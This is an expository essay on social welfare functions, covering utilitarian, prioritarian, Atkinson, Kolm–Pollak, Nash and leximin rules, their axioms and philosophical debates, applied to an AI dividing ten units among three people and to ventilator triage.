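# Social welfare functions as allocation rules for AI

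## What a social welfare function is, and why an AI might be given one

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks possible outcomes by how well off each person is in them. Economists use such rules to compare tax schedules, climate policies and health programmes, where almost any choice makes some people better off and others worse off. The idea goes back to a 1938 article by Abram Bergson. Adler and Norheim recount in *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022) that interest revived after 1970, when Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* gave the theory a new basis. Social welfare functions are relevant to AI developers because software already helps to ration public services. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes public agencies experimenting with algorithms that allocate support to jobseekers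 and police to neighbourhoods. Whoever builds such a system has to decide, explicitly or not, which allocations count as better.

A social welfare function ranks welfare distributions. A welfare distribution is a list of numbers, one per person, each representing how well that person's life goes. With n people, outcome x has the list (w₁(x), w₂(x), …, wₙ(x)). For any two lists, the function ranks one as better or both as equally good, and the outcomes are ranked in the same order as their lists. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024), separates the measure that produces the numbers from the rule that ranks the lists. This is useful because either wrong numbers or a poor rule alone can lead to a bad decision.

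Many rules fit this description. Utilitarian rules add up welfare, prioritarian rules add it up with extra weight on gains to the worse off, leximin puts the worst-off person first, and sufficientarian rules put people below a threshold of "enough" first. Some of these rules give each list a score, but a rule can rank lists without one. Leximin ranks any two lists, although no numerical score reproduces its ranking.

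### Ana, Ben and Cal

Suppose an AI has 10 units of a resource to divide among three people, and it can split units into fractions of any size. A person's conversion rate is the amount of welfare they gain from one unit.

| Person | Starting welfare | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 |
| Cal | 8 | 2 |

If Ana gets *a* units, Ben *b* and Cal *c*, the welfare distribution is (1 + 0.5*a*, 4 + *b*, 8 + 2*c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are never negative and add up to at most 10. Giving everything to Ana produces (6, 4, 8), giving everything to Cal produces (1, 4, 28), and a split of 4, 3 and 3 produces (3, 7, 14). A social welfare function ranks these distributions and all the others the AI could bring about.

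The example is deliberately set up so that the person who has least also gains least from each unit. Ana might, for instance, have an illness that reduces how much she benefits from money. Kuppler and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that a given amount of the resource is equally valuable to everyone. The total gain would then be the same however the AI split the units, and nobody would have to weigh the size of a benefit against the recipient's need. The example still simplifies by assuming that conversion rates stay constant however many units a person already has, and that the AI has exact values for all six numbers.

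### Outcomes without histories

The lists describe where people end up, not how they got there. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick contrasted end-state principles, which judge a distribution by who has what, with historical principles, which judge it by how it came about. Nozick defended a historical theory in which people are entitled to what they justly acquired from nature or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. Past injustices call for repair, and any distribution that meets these conditions is just, however unequal. A social welfare function is an end-state rule, so an AI needs much less information to apply it. To divide the ten units, the AI needs six numbers. To apply Nozick's theory, it would need to know who made the units, whether anyone gave them up under threat, and whether Cal's comfortable start goes back to a theft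 from Ana's grandparents. No such records exist for most of the world's property. Nozick also complained that end-state theorists treat goods like manna from heaven, when people make them and have claims to them from the start. The example avoids this complaint only because it stipulates that nobody has a prior claim to the units, so the complaint would still apply to an AI that redistributed what people already own.

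A rule can judge end states without considering welfare, as a rule that gives everyone equal resources does. Social welfare functions rest on a stronger assumption, welfarism, which holds that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the people in it. Sen, who criticised welfarism, defined it as requiring that judgments of states of affairs rest "exclusively" on the individual utilities in them and increase with those utilities (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). If each person has the same utility in two outcomes, the outcomes are therefore equally good, even if one of them involves a broken promise or a violated right.

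The framework leaves open what welfare is. Adler allows the numbers to measure pleasant experience, the satisfaction of preferences, or the possession of objective goods such as health, so a loss of freedom can count if it makes someone's life go worse. Adler and Norheim mention two standing objections to the function. One is that it ignores responsibility, so Ana's number is 1 whether she fell ill or gambled her savings away. The other is that it ignores deontological constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do to people even for the sake of a better result. Adler and Norheim reply that someone who accepts such constraints can still use the function for the part of ethics that deals with outcomes. For an AI, this would presumably mean adding a filter, which the function itself does not supply, to remove forbidden options before the ranking starts.

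### Why rankings alone are not enough

Welfare numbers are hard to come by, so it is tempting to do without them and only ask people how they rank the outcomes. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this runs into trouble. Suppose three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. Arrow showed that the problem is not peculiar to voting. With more than two options, no procedure can accept every combination of individual rankings, always return a ranking without cycles, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and compare any two options by looking only at people's preferences between those two. (Arrow also used the name "social welfare function" for these procedures, but their inputs are rankings where Adler's are welfare numbers.)

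The rankings contain no information about who is badly off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a transfer from Peter, who is rich, to Paul, who is poor. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, Paul would still favour it and Peter would still oppose it, so a welfarist who knows only their preferences has to judge both transfers alike. Sen avoided the impossibility by letting the procedure use welfare numbers that can be compared between people. He showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another is not enough, because the impossibility remains if one person's scale can't be compared with another's. With comparisons, both utilitarian sums and rules that favour the worst-off become possible.

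There are other ways around this problem. For example, majority voting works well when an odd number of voters have preferences that line up along a single dimension, such as left to right in politics. But it doesn't help in dividing a resource, because however the AI splits the ten units, at least one pair among Ana, Ben and Cal would vote to divide the third person's portion between themselves.

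### Five axioms

When welfare numbers can be compared between people, there are too many acceptable rules rather than too few. Theorists narrow the choice with axioms, which are conditions that a ranking of welfare distributions ought to meet. In the two-person examples that follow, (3, 9) means that one person has welfare 3 and the other has 9.

The version of *Pareto* that Adler uses has two parts. If everyone is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. If someone is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off, that one is better, so (4, 6) is better than (4, 5). Applied to the ten units, Pareto rules out leaving any unused, because every unit helps somebody. It doesn't rank the divisions that use all ten units, because moving from one to another always makes someone worse off.

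*Anonymity* makes the welfare distributions (2, 7) and (7, 2) equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* says that what matters is "the pattern of well-being in an outcome, impartially described". An AI whose rule meets this axiom cannot count its owner's welfare for more than a stranger's.

Under *Pigou–Dalton*, an equality axiom named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, an outcome is better if welfare passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one without loss, the gap between them shrinks, and nobody else is affected. So (5, 7) is better than (3, 9). The axiom applies to transfers of welfare, not resources. Moving one unit from Cal's share to Ana's lowers Cal's welfare by 2 and raises Ana's by 0.5, so three quarters of the welfare is lost and Pigou–Dalton does not apply. Adler calls this a leaky transfer. The amount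 of leakage a rule allows, from none to any amount, is a good measure of how much priority it gives to the worse off.

*Separability* requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare levels of people whom the choice does not affect. With two people, this adds nothing to Pareto, which already ranks (4, 5) above (3, 5) and (4, 9) above (3, 9), and does so whatever the second person's level. With three or more people, separability can exclude rules that satisfy Pareto. Suppose Ana and Ben can be at either (2, 11) or (5, 6), and a rule multiplies the lowest welfare by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. If Cal is at 20 in both outcomes, (2, 11) wins by 48 to 47. If Cal is at 1 in both, (5, 6) wins by 19 to 18. The choice does not affect Cal, yet Cal's level reverses the ranking, so the rule violates separability.

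Some egalitarians would accept that. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Adler and Norheim discuss, holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and on that view each person's level of welfare is relevant to everyone else's. But an AI without a separable rule may need welfare figures for the whole population before it can help two people, whereas a separable rule would let it ignore everyone its decision does not affect.

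*Continuity* requires that sufficiently small changes in welfare never overturn a strict ranking. If (5, 20) is better than (5, 5), it must remain better when the first person's welfare drops from 5 to some number just under 5. Leximin violates this requirement. It ranks (5, 20) above (5, 5) because the worst-off are level and the second person breaks the tie, but it ranks (5, 5) above (4.999, 20), and would do so however small the drop below 5. This matters for a system that works from estimates, because no estimate of welfare is accurate to three decimal places. A small error can also change a continuous rule's ranking, but only between outcomes that the rule rates as nearly equal.

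Adler and Norheim report that Pareto, anonymity, separability and continuity together leave a class of additive rules that includes both the utilitarian and the prioritarian ones. Within that class, only the prioritarian rules also satisfy Pigou–Dalton, so anyone who wants a different rule has to say which axiom they would give up.

### The case for giving one to an AI

An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network. The system succeeds, but political polarization rises and the developer does not change course. The paper distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system's goals fit those of its operator, from social alignment, in which they fit the goals of society, taking into account the effects on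 everyone concerned. Its benchmark for social alignment is an imagined society that has a complete ranking of all the relevant options and builds, runs and controls the AI itself. A social welfare function can express such a ranking by giving each option a score, and the AI then picks the option with the highest score. That option may harm some people, since a system that displaces some workers but creates a great deal of value may still be worth having after their losses are counted.

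Social welfare functions are appealing partly for a technical reason. Developers commonly train AI systems to maximize a numerical objective, and a social welfare function has the same form because it assigns a number to each state of society.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, add that developers who train for accuracy are already using a social welfare function without having picked it. Such training maximizes an average in which each person counts as 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong, with equal weight for all. In their example, a school has money to help some students through an exit exam. It trains a model on past students to predict for whom aid will work, and admits new students on that basis. This aims at the largest number of successes, without considering how badly off the students are or how much each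 would benefit from passing. For Ana, Ben and Cal, that would mean ignoring both columns of the table. The remedy Rosenfeld and Xu propose is looser than the functions described above, because it lets a planner weight people by their characteristics, for instance to favour a disadvantaged group, which can break anonymity.

If an AI applies some welfare function anyway, it seems better to choose that function deliberately. Korinek and Balwit warn, however, that imposing a bad one will do social harm "even with the best of intentions". They point out that the usual functions leave out deontological considerations. A developer could enter a rights violation as a negative number, but it is hard to know how large the number should be. They also doubt that society has a complete ranking of outcomes to express, and cite Arrow's theorem in support. The theorem supports this doubt less than it seems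 to, because its impossibility result does not hold when welfare can be compared between people. But people can still disagree about which function to use, so the worry is justified on that point. Korinek and Balwit also observe that even a perfect altruist in charge of an AI becomes a dictator once the altruist's idea of what society wants differs from what society actually wants.

Their fallback is to align AI systems only with the comparisons that people generally agree on, such as that saving lives is good, and to leave the contested ones to political institutions or individual freedom. This would settle very little for Ana, Ben and Cal. Nearly everyone would agree that the AI should not throw units away, but people disagree about whether the next unit should go to Ana, who has the least, or to Cal, who would gain four times as much from it. Withholding the units until people agree is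 also an allocation, and it is a bad one by the Pareto axiom.

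## Adding up welfare: the utilitarian and prioritarian rules

The utilitarian rule scores an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare:

w₁(x) + w₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)

Under the utilitarian rule, the outcome with the larger total welfare is better. A point of welfare counts the same whoever receives it, so a loss to one person is acceptable whenever other people gain more in total than that person loses. Jeremy Bentham popularized the idea in the late eighteenth century, and its best-known modern defence is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about choice under uncertainty.

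For the ten units, the total is 13 + 0.5*a* + *b* + 2*c*. Each unit adds its recipient's conversion rate to the total, and Cal's is the highest. The AI therefore gives all ten units to Cal, which produces (1, 4, 28) and a total of 33. Nobody's starting welfare affects this choice. If Ana had started at 8 and Cal at 1, Cal would still get everything. (Critics push this to an extreme with the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains more from every resource than anyone else could.)

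The utilitarian rule satisfies four of the five axioms. Raising anyone's welfare raises the total (Pareto), reordering the numbers leaves it unchanged (anonymity), and small changes in welfare change it only slightly (continuity). The rule is also separable, because the terms for unaffected people cancel out when the AI compares two totals. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, point out that a separable rule can be applied within a subgroup and still agree with the rule for everyone. The utilitarian rule fails Pigou–Dalton because (3, 9) and (5, 7) both add up to 12, so it rates them as equally good.

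The prioritarian rule also adds up one term per person, but it transforms each person's welfare first:

g(w₁(x)) + g(w₂(x)) + … + g(wₙ(x))

The function g must be strictly increasing, so that more welfare always counts for more, and strictly concave, so that each further point of welfare adds less than the one before. *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism* (Enflo, 2022) gives an example in which g is the square root. Four people with welfare levels (9, 16, 0, 4) then score 3 + 4 + 0 + 2 = 9, while four people with levels (0, 25, 0, 4) score 0 + 5 + 0 + 2 = 7. Both distributions contain 29 points of welfare, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between them.

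The prioritarian rule satisfies Pigou–Dalton because g is concave. When welfare passes from a better-off person to a worse-off one, the recipient's gain raises the score by more than the giver's loss lowers it, since the curve is steeper at lower levels of welfare. The other four axioms hold for the same reasons as before, so prioritarian rules satisfy all five. But the axioms do not determine a single function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that prioritarianism is a family of rankings, one for each choice of g, whereas utilitarianism is a single ranking.

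### Priority is not diminishing returns

Prioritarianism is different from the observation that money does more good for the poor than for the rich, though the two are easy to confuse. A utilitarian can accept that observation and favour redistribution because of it. Blackorby and colleagues stress that a rule can give no weight to how a fixed total of welfare is distributed and still give weight to income inequality, since the distribution of income affects how much welfare there is.

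This doesn't show in the running example because its conversion rates are constant. Suppose instead that each person's gain is their conversion rate multiplied by the square root of the units they receive. Each person then gains most from their first units, so the utilitarian rule spreads the resource. It gives Ana about 0.5 units, Ben 1.9 and Cal 7.6, for a distribution of roughly (1.35, 5.38, 13.52). Cal still gets the most and Ana the least, because the rule allocates by the size of the gains and not by need.

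A prioritarian first works out how much each person's welfare would rise, then gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their income, so someone with an income of £100 has welfare 10 and someone with £400 has welfare 20. An extra pound then raises the poorer person's welfare by twice as much, and a utilitarian counts it as worth twice as much. If g is the logarithm, a prioritarian also counts each point of welfare for twice as much when it goes to the person at 10, so the pound is worth four times as much when the poorer person gets it. The first doubling comes from what money does for people, and the second from a moral judgment about whose welfare matters more.

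*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) keeps these two steps separate in its proposal for AI systems. Each person has a utility function that converts resources into benefit. This function can be a straight line, or it can flatten out when returns diminish. A separate social welfare function then combines the results. In the paper's example, a bank uses AI to decide on mortgages. The utility function accounts for the larger benefit a loan might bring to an applicant who is less well off. The bank might also prefer to lend to disadvantaged applicants even when they are somewhat more likely to default, and the social welfare function accounts for that preference.

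A developer who merges the steps can lose track of what the system is doing. Adding up the logarithms of people's incomes is a utilitarian rule if welfare is the logarithm of income and a prioritarian rule if welfare is income itself, though the allocations are the same. But if the numbers already measure welfare as the logarithm of income, and the developer takes another logarithm to give priority to the worse off, the system will favour the poor much more strongly. It therefore matters whether the numbers stand for money or welfare.

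### The Atkinson family

The most widely used choices of g come from a family named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or g(w) = log w when γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse-off receive. At γ = 0 the formula is the utilitarian sum, and as γ grows, the welfare of the worst-off person increasingly determines the result. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) recounts that Atkinson introduced the measure in 1970 to assess the distribution of income. This section applies it to welfare. The welfare numbers have to be positive, so the results depend on where the zero of the scale lies.

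A small gain to a person with welfare w counts for w^(−γ) per point, so if one person has twice the welfare of another, a point for the worse-off person counts 2^γ times as much. At γ = 1 it counts twice as much, and a small transfer from the better-off person to the worse-off one is still an improvement if just under half of the welfare is lost along the way. At γ = 2 it counts four times as much, and just under three quarters can be lost.

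At the best allocation in the running example, the AI cannot raise the score by moving a small fraction of a unit from one person to another. A unit gives a person with conversion rate r and welfare w a gain of r points, each weighted by w^(−γ), so r/w^γ must be the same for everyone who receives a share.

With γ = 1, this makes final welfare proportional to the conversion rates. If Ben ends at k, Ana ends at k/2 and Cal at 2k. To reach these levels, Ana needs k − 2 units, Ben k − 4 and Cal k − 4. These add up to 3k − 10, which must equal 10, so k is 20/3. The distribution is (3.33, 6.67, 13.33).

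With γ = 2, each person's final welfare is proportional to the square root of their conversion rate, so Ana ends at 0.707k, the second person at k and Cal at 1.414k. They need 1.414k − 2, k − 4 and 0.707k − 4 units respectively. These amounts sum to 10 when k ≈ 6.41, which gives final welfare levels of about (4.53, 6.41, 9.06).

| Rule | Units to Ana, Ben, Cal | Welfare distribution | Total welfare |
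|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0, 0, 10 | (1, 4, 28) | 33 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 4.67, 2.67, 2.67 | (3.33, 6.67, 13.33) | 23.33 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 7.06, 2.41, 0.53 | (4.53, 6.41, 9.06) | 20 |

Cal ends with four times Ana's welfare under γ = 1 and twice Ana's welfare under γ = 2. These ratios follow from the leak. When a unit moves from Cal to Ana, Cal loses four points for each point Ana gains, so the transfer is worthwhile only while a point for Ana counts more than four times as much as a point for Cal.

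A prioritarian rule does not guarantee that the worst-off person gets anything. For any γ below about 0.36, the rule gives all ten units to Cal, as the utilitarian rule does. For any γ above about 2.8, it gives Cal nothing. A developer who says only that an AI "gives priority to the worse off" has therefore not specified whether Cal gets all of the units, some of them or none.

Atkinson's measure can also be used to calculate how much average welfare a given γ would give up for equality. Economists call the level of welfare that would be just as good as a given distribution if everyone had it the "equally distributed equivalent". The utilitarian allocation (1, 4, 28) has an average of 11, but it is only as good as everyone being at 4.82 under γ = 1, or at 2.33 under γ = 2. Someone who finds it absurd to give up that much average welfare for equality has a reason to choose a smaller γ.

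### The Nash product

The prioritarian rule with γ = 1 adds up the logarithms of the welfare numbers, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the numbers themselves. The rule therefore chooses the distribution with the largest product w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ. Economists call this product the Nash social welfare function, after the mathematician John Nash. The product is 112 for the utilitarian allocation, about 263 for the γ = 2 allocation, and about 296 for (3.33, 6.67, 13.33), the largest the AI can reach.

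The product favours balance because adding a given number of points increases a small number by a larger factor than a large one. Raising one person from 2 to 4 doubles the product, as does raising another from 10 to 20, which takes five times as many points. This also explains the units in the table. At Ana's conversion rate, her starting welfare of 1 is worth 2 units, and Ben's and Cal's are worth 4 each at theirs. The rule brings each person's total to 6.67 units, and the differences in conversion rates have no further effect.

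Nash's own theory of bargaining, though, multiplies people's gains compared with having no agreement. If the AI maximized the product of the gains from the ten units, ignoring starting welfare, it would split the units equally, giving each person 3.33 and Ana no priority. A system described as maximizing "Nash welfare" could be doing either, but only the version that uses levels of welfare is a prioritarian rule in the sense used here.

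### Ratios or gaps: the Kolm–Pollak family

In the Atkinson family, the extra weight for the worse off depends on the ratio between two people's welfare, so doubling everyone's welfare never changes a ranking. But ratios may not be what matters. Echenique and colleagues quote the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm on the agreements that ended the French general strike of May 1968, which raised all pay by 13%. Labourers who earned 80 pounds a month received about 10 more, and executives who earned 800 received about 100 more. The ratio stayed the same, but the gap widened from 720 to 810 pounds, and the radicals felt cheated.

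The Kolm–Pollak family, named after Kolm and the economist Robert Pollak, makes the extra weight depend on the gap:

g(w) = −e^(−κw), with κ greater than 0

A larger κ (kappa) gives stronger priority to the worse off. Adding the same number to everyone's welfare never changes a ranking, so these rules do not need a meaningful zero and can handle negative welfare. They do need a unit of fixed size, so that a gap of 3 always represents the same difference in welfare.

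When κ ≈ 0.231, a point counts twice as much for a person who is 3 points lower. Ben's conversion rate is twice Ana's, and Cal's is twice Ben's, so the best allocation leaves Ana exactly 3 points below Ben and Ben exactly 3 points below Cal. If Ben ends at k, Ana ends at k − 3 and Cal at k + 3. Ana then needs 2k − 8 units, Ben k − 4 and Cal (k − 5)/2, which add up to 10 when k is 7. Ana gets 6 units, Ben 3 and Cal 1, and the distribution is (4, 7, 10).

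That is close to the result for γ = 2, and in a single modest problem the two families are hard to tell apart. They diverge at high welfare levels. If two people are at 1,000 and 1,003, the Atkinson rule with γ = 2 gives a point nearly the same weight whoever receives it, while this Kolm–Pollak rule still counts it double for the person at 1,000. It seems hard to believe that so small a relative difference should matter so much, which may be a reason to prefer a rule based on ratios if the AI will deal with a wide range of welfare levels.

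### Parfit's case for priority

Philosophers began to discuss priority intensively after Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, which starts from a case described by Thomas Nagel. A parent of two children can move to a city, where one child can get treatment for a painful disability, or to a suburb, where the other child, who is healthy, would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would gain from the city. Parfit gives the outcomes as (20, 10) for the city and (25, 9) for the suburb, with the healthy child first. The utilitarian rule favours the suburb, where total welfare is 34 rather than 30. Nagel nevertheless thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, and called moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

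Parfit saw two ideas in this. One is that inequality is bad in itself. The other, which he named the Priority View, is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". Utilitarians also tend to help the badly off first, because the badly off are often easier to help. The Priority View applies even when they are harder to help, as Ana is.

Parfit thought that only judgment could settle how much priority to give, and Nagel's case shows how much depends on this. Under γ = 1 the suburb still wins, because 25 × 9 is 225 and 20 × 10 is 200. Within the Atkinson family, the city wins only when γ exceeds about 1.9. So a person can accept the Priority View and still reject Nagel's conclusion. (Parfit warned that the figures suggest a precision that does not exist, so 1.9 is not a measurement of anyone's values.)

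Parfit explains how priority differs from equality by comparing being badly off with being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on the Priority View, a benefit to a badly off person matters more because their own welfare is low, and it would matter just as much if nobody else were better off.

Parfit's main argument for preferring priority to equality is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in at least one respect, however it happens. If a disaster blinded everyone who could see, the inequality between sighted and blind people would disappear, but nobody would be better off. An egalitarian would have to say that the result is better in one respect, which many people find absurd. The Priority View avoids this implication because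 it never counts a loss as good unless someone benefits.

Priority can also support many of the conclusions that make equality attractive. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves do not know of each other. In one outcome, half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 145. The first outcome has the higher average, but one might still prefer the second. An egalitarian would have to explain this by saying that inequality is bad even between people who will never meet. A prioritarian can say that the people at 100 have the stronger claim. The logarithmic rule also ranks the second outcome higher, since it rates the first as equal to everyone being at about 141.

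The levelling-down objection is weaker than it first looks. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, and they can say that the disaster makes things much worse overall while improving them in one respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some may not be bothered by this. The objection also doesn't favor prioritarianism over utilitarianism, because a utilitarian sees nothing good in levelling down either. Parfit's case against utilitarianism rests on the judgment that a smaller benefit to a worse-off person can matter more than a larger benefit to someone better off, and he gives people who don't share that judgment about Nagel's children little reason to change their minds.

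### Does the difference show up in rankings?

An AI with a social welfare function uses only the overall ranking, so if valuing equality and valuing priority always led to the same rankings, the choice between them would not affect what the AI does.

An egalitarian could adopt every prioritarian rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports the Decomposition Theorem, which shows that any welfarist ranking that satisfies Pigou–Dalton and continuity can be written as total welfare minus a measure of inequality. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the allocation (1, 4, 28) is as good as three people at 4.82 each, or 14.5 in total. Its value can therefore be written as its actual total of 33 minus an inequality penalty of 18.5. The allocation (3.33, 6.67, 13.33) has a total of 23.3 and a penalty of 3.3, which leaves 20. Ranking allocations by total minus penalty gives the same order as adding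 up the logarithms.

Whether the reverse holds is disputed. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, argues that it does not, because prioritarian rules are separable and egalitarian ones are not. Enflo gives a simplified version of an argument of this kind with four distributions:

- A: (2, 2, 2, 2)
- B: (4, 1, 2, 2)
- C: (2, 2, 1, 1)
- D: (4, 1, 1, 1)

Moving from A to B affects only the first two people, and moving from C to D makes the same changes, so a separable rule that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. An egalitarian might instead prefer A to B because A is perfectly equal, and D to C because C is unequal anyway and D has the larger total.

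Enflo replies that this begs the question by assuming that a prioritarian's ranking has to be separable. On Enflo's account, a rule is prioritarian if, whenever either of two people could receive the same increase, giving it to the worse-off one is better. A rule is egalitarian if, when two distributions have the same total and differ only in the welfare of one pair of people, the one with the more equal pair is better. Enflo proves that these conditions are equivalent. For example, suppose two people are at (3, 7) and one of them can receive an increase of 2. The possible results, (5, 7) and (3, 9), have the same total, and helping the worse-off person always produces the smaller gap.

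The proof is correct, but it settles less than Enflo's title suggests. Both conditions amount to Pigou–Dalton, and the dispute is about whether a prioritarian must also accept separability. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a version of prioritarianism that rejects it. On her view, benefits to people who are worse off than others get extra weight because of their relative position, although neither inequality nor being worse off than others is bad in itself. Parfit would not have called this the Priority View, since it makes other people's welfare relevant. Fleurbaey (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, suggests separating the reasons for a ranking from its content, and notes that one can value both equality and separability. Separating them seems the most useful approach for AI, because a developer has to decide whether the welfare of unaffected people should be able to change a decision,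 but can leave open whether inequality is bad in itself.

The usual definition of the priority view assumes that the sizes of people's welfare gains can be compared before g is applied. In *Risk-Free Approaches to the Priority View*, McCarthy (2012) argues that the standard defences of this definition fail and that the priority view makes no sense unless it is stated in terms of risk. To see why the assumption matters, suppose the AI replaced each person's welfare by its logarithm and called the new numbers "welfare". The prioritarian rule with γ = 1 would then become the utilitarian rule and choose the same allocation. The two rules differ only if there is some independent fact about whether Ana's move from 1 to 2 is as large a gain as Cal's move from 8 to 9. In *The Priority View*, McCarthy later offers a definition based on risk that does not need such measurements, but concludes that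 the view still fails.

Many defenders of priority believe that such facts exist, and Parfit explicitly assumes that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it. A developer who cannot say what makes two gains equal cannot tell how much priority a given γ adds.

### Inequality aversion that changes with circumstances

So far, γ and κ have been fixed numbers. Echenique and colleagues study rules in which the weight given to inequality depends on how well off people are overall. Their main example is medical triage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but many emergency guidelines give priority to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for instance, were designed to save the most lives.

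An allocation rule can contradict itself if it maximizes average welfare when overall welfare is below a threshold and helps the worst-off patient when it is above. Suppose that a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival are 0.4 and 0.5, and that the ventilator doubles the chance of whoever gets it. Treating the weaker patient produces (0.8, 0.5), and treating the stronger produces (0.4, 1.0). With a threshold of 0.6, maximizing the average means treating the stronger patient. The average is then 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the rule should have helped the worst-off patient instead. Helping the worst-off means treating the weaker patient, which leaves the lowest chance at 0.5. Judged by the lowest chance, welfare is below the threshold, so the rule should have maximized the average.

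Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the level of welfare used to choose the weights be the same as the level that those weights produce. In their simplest version, the overall score v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

The average gets almost all the weight when v is near 0, and the worst-off person gets almost all of it when v is near 1. Solving for v gives average / (1 + average − lowest). In the example, treating the stronger patient scores 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, and treating the weaker scores 0.65/1.15, or about 0.57, so the ventilator goes to the weaker patient. If a disaster cuts both chances to a tenth of what they were, 0.04 and 0.05, treating the stronger patient scores about 0.068 and treating the weaker about 0.064, so the ventilator goes to the stronger patient instead.

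No rule in the Atkinson family can do this. Its rankings depend only on ratios, so with γ = 2 the weaker patient gets the ventilator in both cases. The new rules are based on an axiom called increasing inequality aversion, which requires that an unequal outcome that is better than an equal one remain better when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion.

The paper also applies the rule to a large population in which a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 0.1 to 0.2 for vulnerable patients and from 0.5 to 1 for the rest. If there are enough ventilators for 60% of patients, the vulnerable go first only when they make up less than 20% of the total. If there are too few ventilators to treat every vulnerable patient, the rule always favours the stronger patients, because it depends only on the average and the minimum. Treating nine tenths of the vulnerable patients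 leaves the minimum unchanged, so the rule gives them no priority.

These rules also give up separability, because the weights depend on everyone's welfare. This may be unnecessary. The Kolm–Pollak rules are separable and also satisfy increasing inequality aversion, since shrinking everyone's welfare narrows the gaps. Under such a rule with κ = 5, the weaker patient gets the ventilator in the first case and the stronger patient gets it after the disaster. The rule can't reproduce a guideline that depends on the state of the whole hospital, but it becomes more utilitarian as people's own prospects get worse.

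It is also unclear whether concern for the worst-off should fall in a crisis. Echenique and colleagues also analyse the opposite pattern, where it rises, and give examples from education. When Indonesia's economy shrank by over 13% during the Asian financial crisis, the government directed scholarships to the poorest students. In 2021, the United States made pandemic relief for schools conditional on protecting high-poverty schools from disproportionate cuts. Their theorems describe both patterns but don't establish which is better. A developer whose AI allocates resources in a shortage would need to decide whether that shortage is more like an overwhelmed hospital or a school system in a recession.

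## Helping the worst-off first: leximin

However large γ or κ is, a prioritarian rule will accept a small enough loss to the worst-off person if other people gain enough. Maximin never accepts such a loss. It scores an outcome by its lowest welfare number and ignores the rest:

min(w₁(x), w₂(x), …, wₙ(x))

Maximin goes too far in ignoring everyone except the worst-off. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, compares (1, 7, 8) with (1, 3, 5). Maximin rates them as equally good because both have a minimum of 1, although two people are better off in (1, 7, 8) and nobody is worse off. This violates the Pareto axiom, which economists call "strong Pareto" to distinguish it from a weaker version that applies only when everyone gains. Maximin also violates separability, because its ranking can depend on the welfare of someone the choice doesn't affect. If the first person's welfare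 is 11 in both outcomes, the minimums are 7 and 3, so maximin prefers (11, 7, 8) to (11, 3, 5).

Leximin repairs both faults by breaking ties. It sorts the welfare numbers in each distribution from lowest to highest and compares the lowest. If they are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on until it finds a difference. d'Aspremont's *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (1985) credits the rule to Amartya Sen, who proposed it in 1970. The tie-breaks can matter a lot. In an example from Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism*, a lifeboat can take either two or three of five people, depending on who boards. People in the boat have welfare 10 and people left swimming have welfare 1. Maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, because somebody is left swimming either way. Leximin ranks (1, 1, 10, 10, 10) above (1, 1, 1, 10, 10), so it saves three.

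Under leximin, the AI allocates the ten units by starting with Ana, who has the least. Raising her from 1 to Ben's level of 4 takes 6 units. If she alone received more, Ben would become the worst-off, so the AI then raises them together. Each further point takes 2 units for Ana and 1 for Ben, so the remaining 4 units raise both by 1.33 points, and the final distribution is (5.33, 5.33, 8). In total, Ana gets 8.67 units, Ben 1.33 and Cal none. Total welfare is 18.67, compared with 33 under the utilitarian rule.

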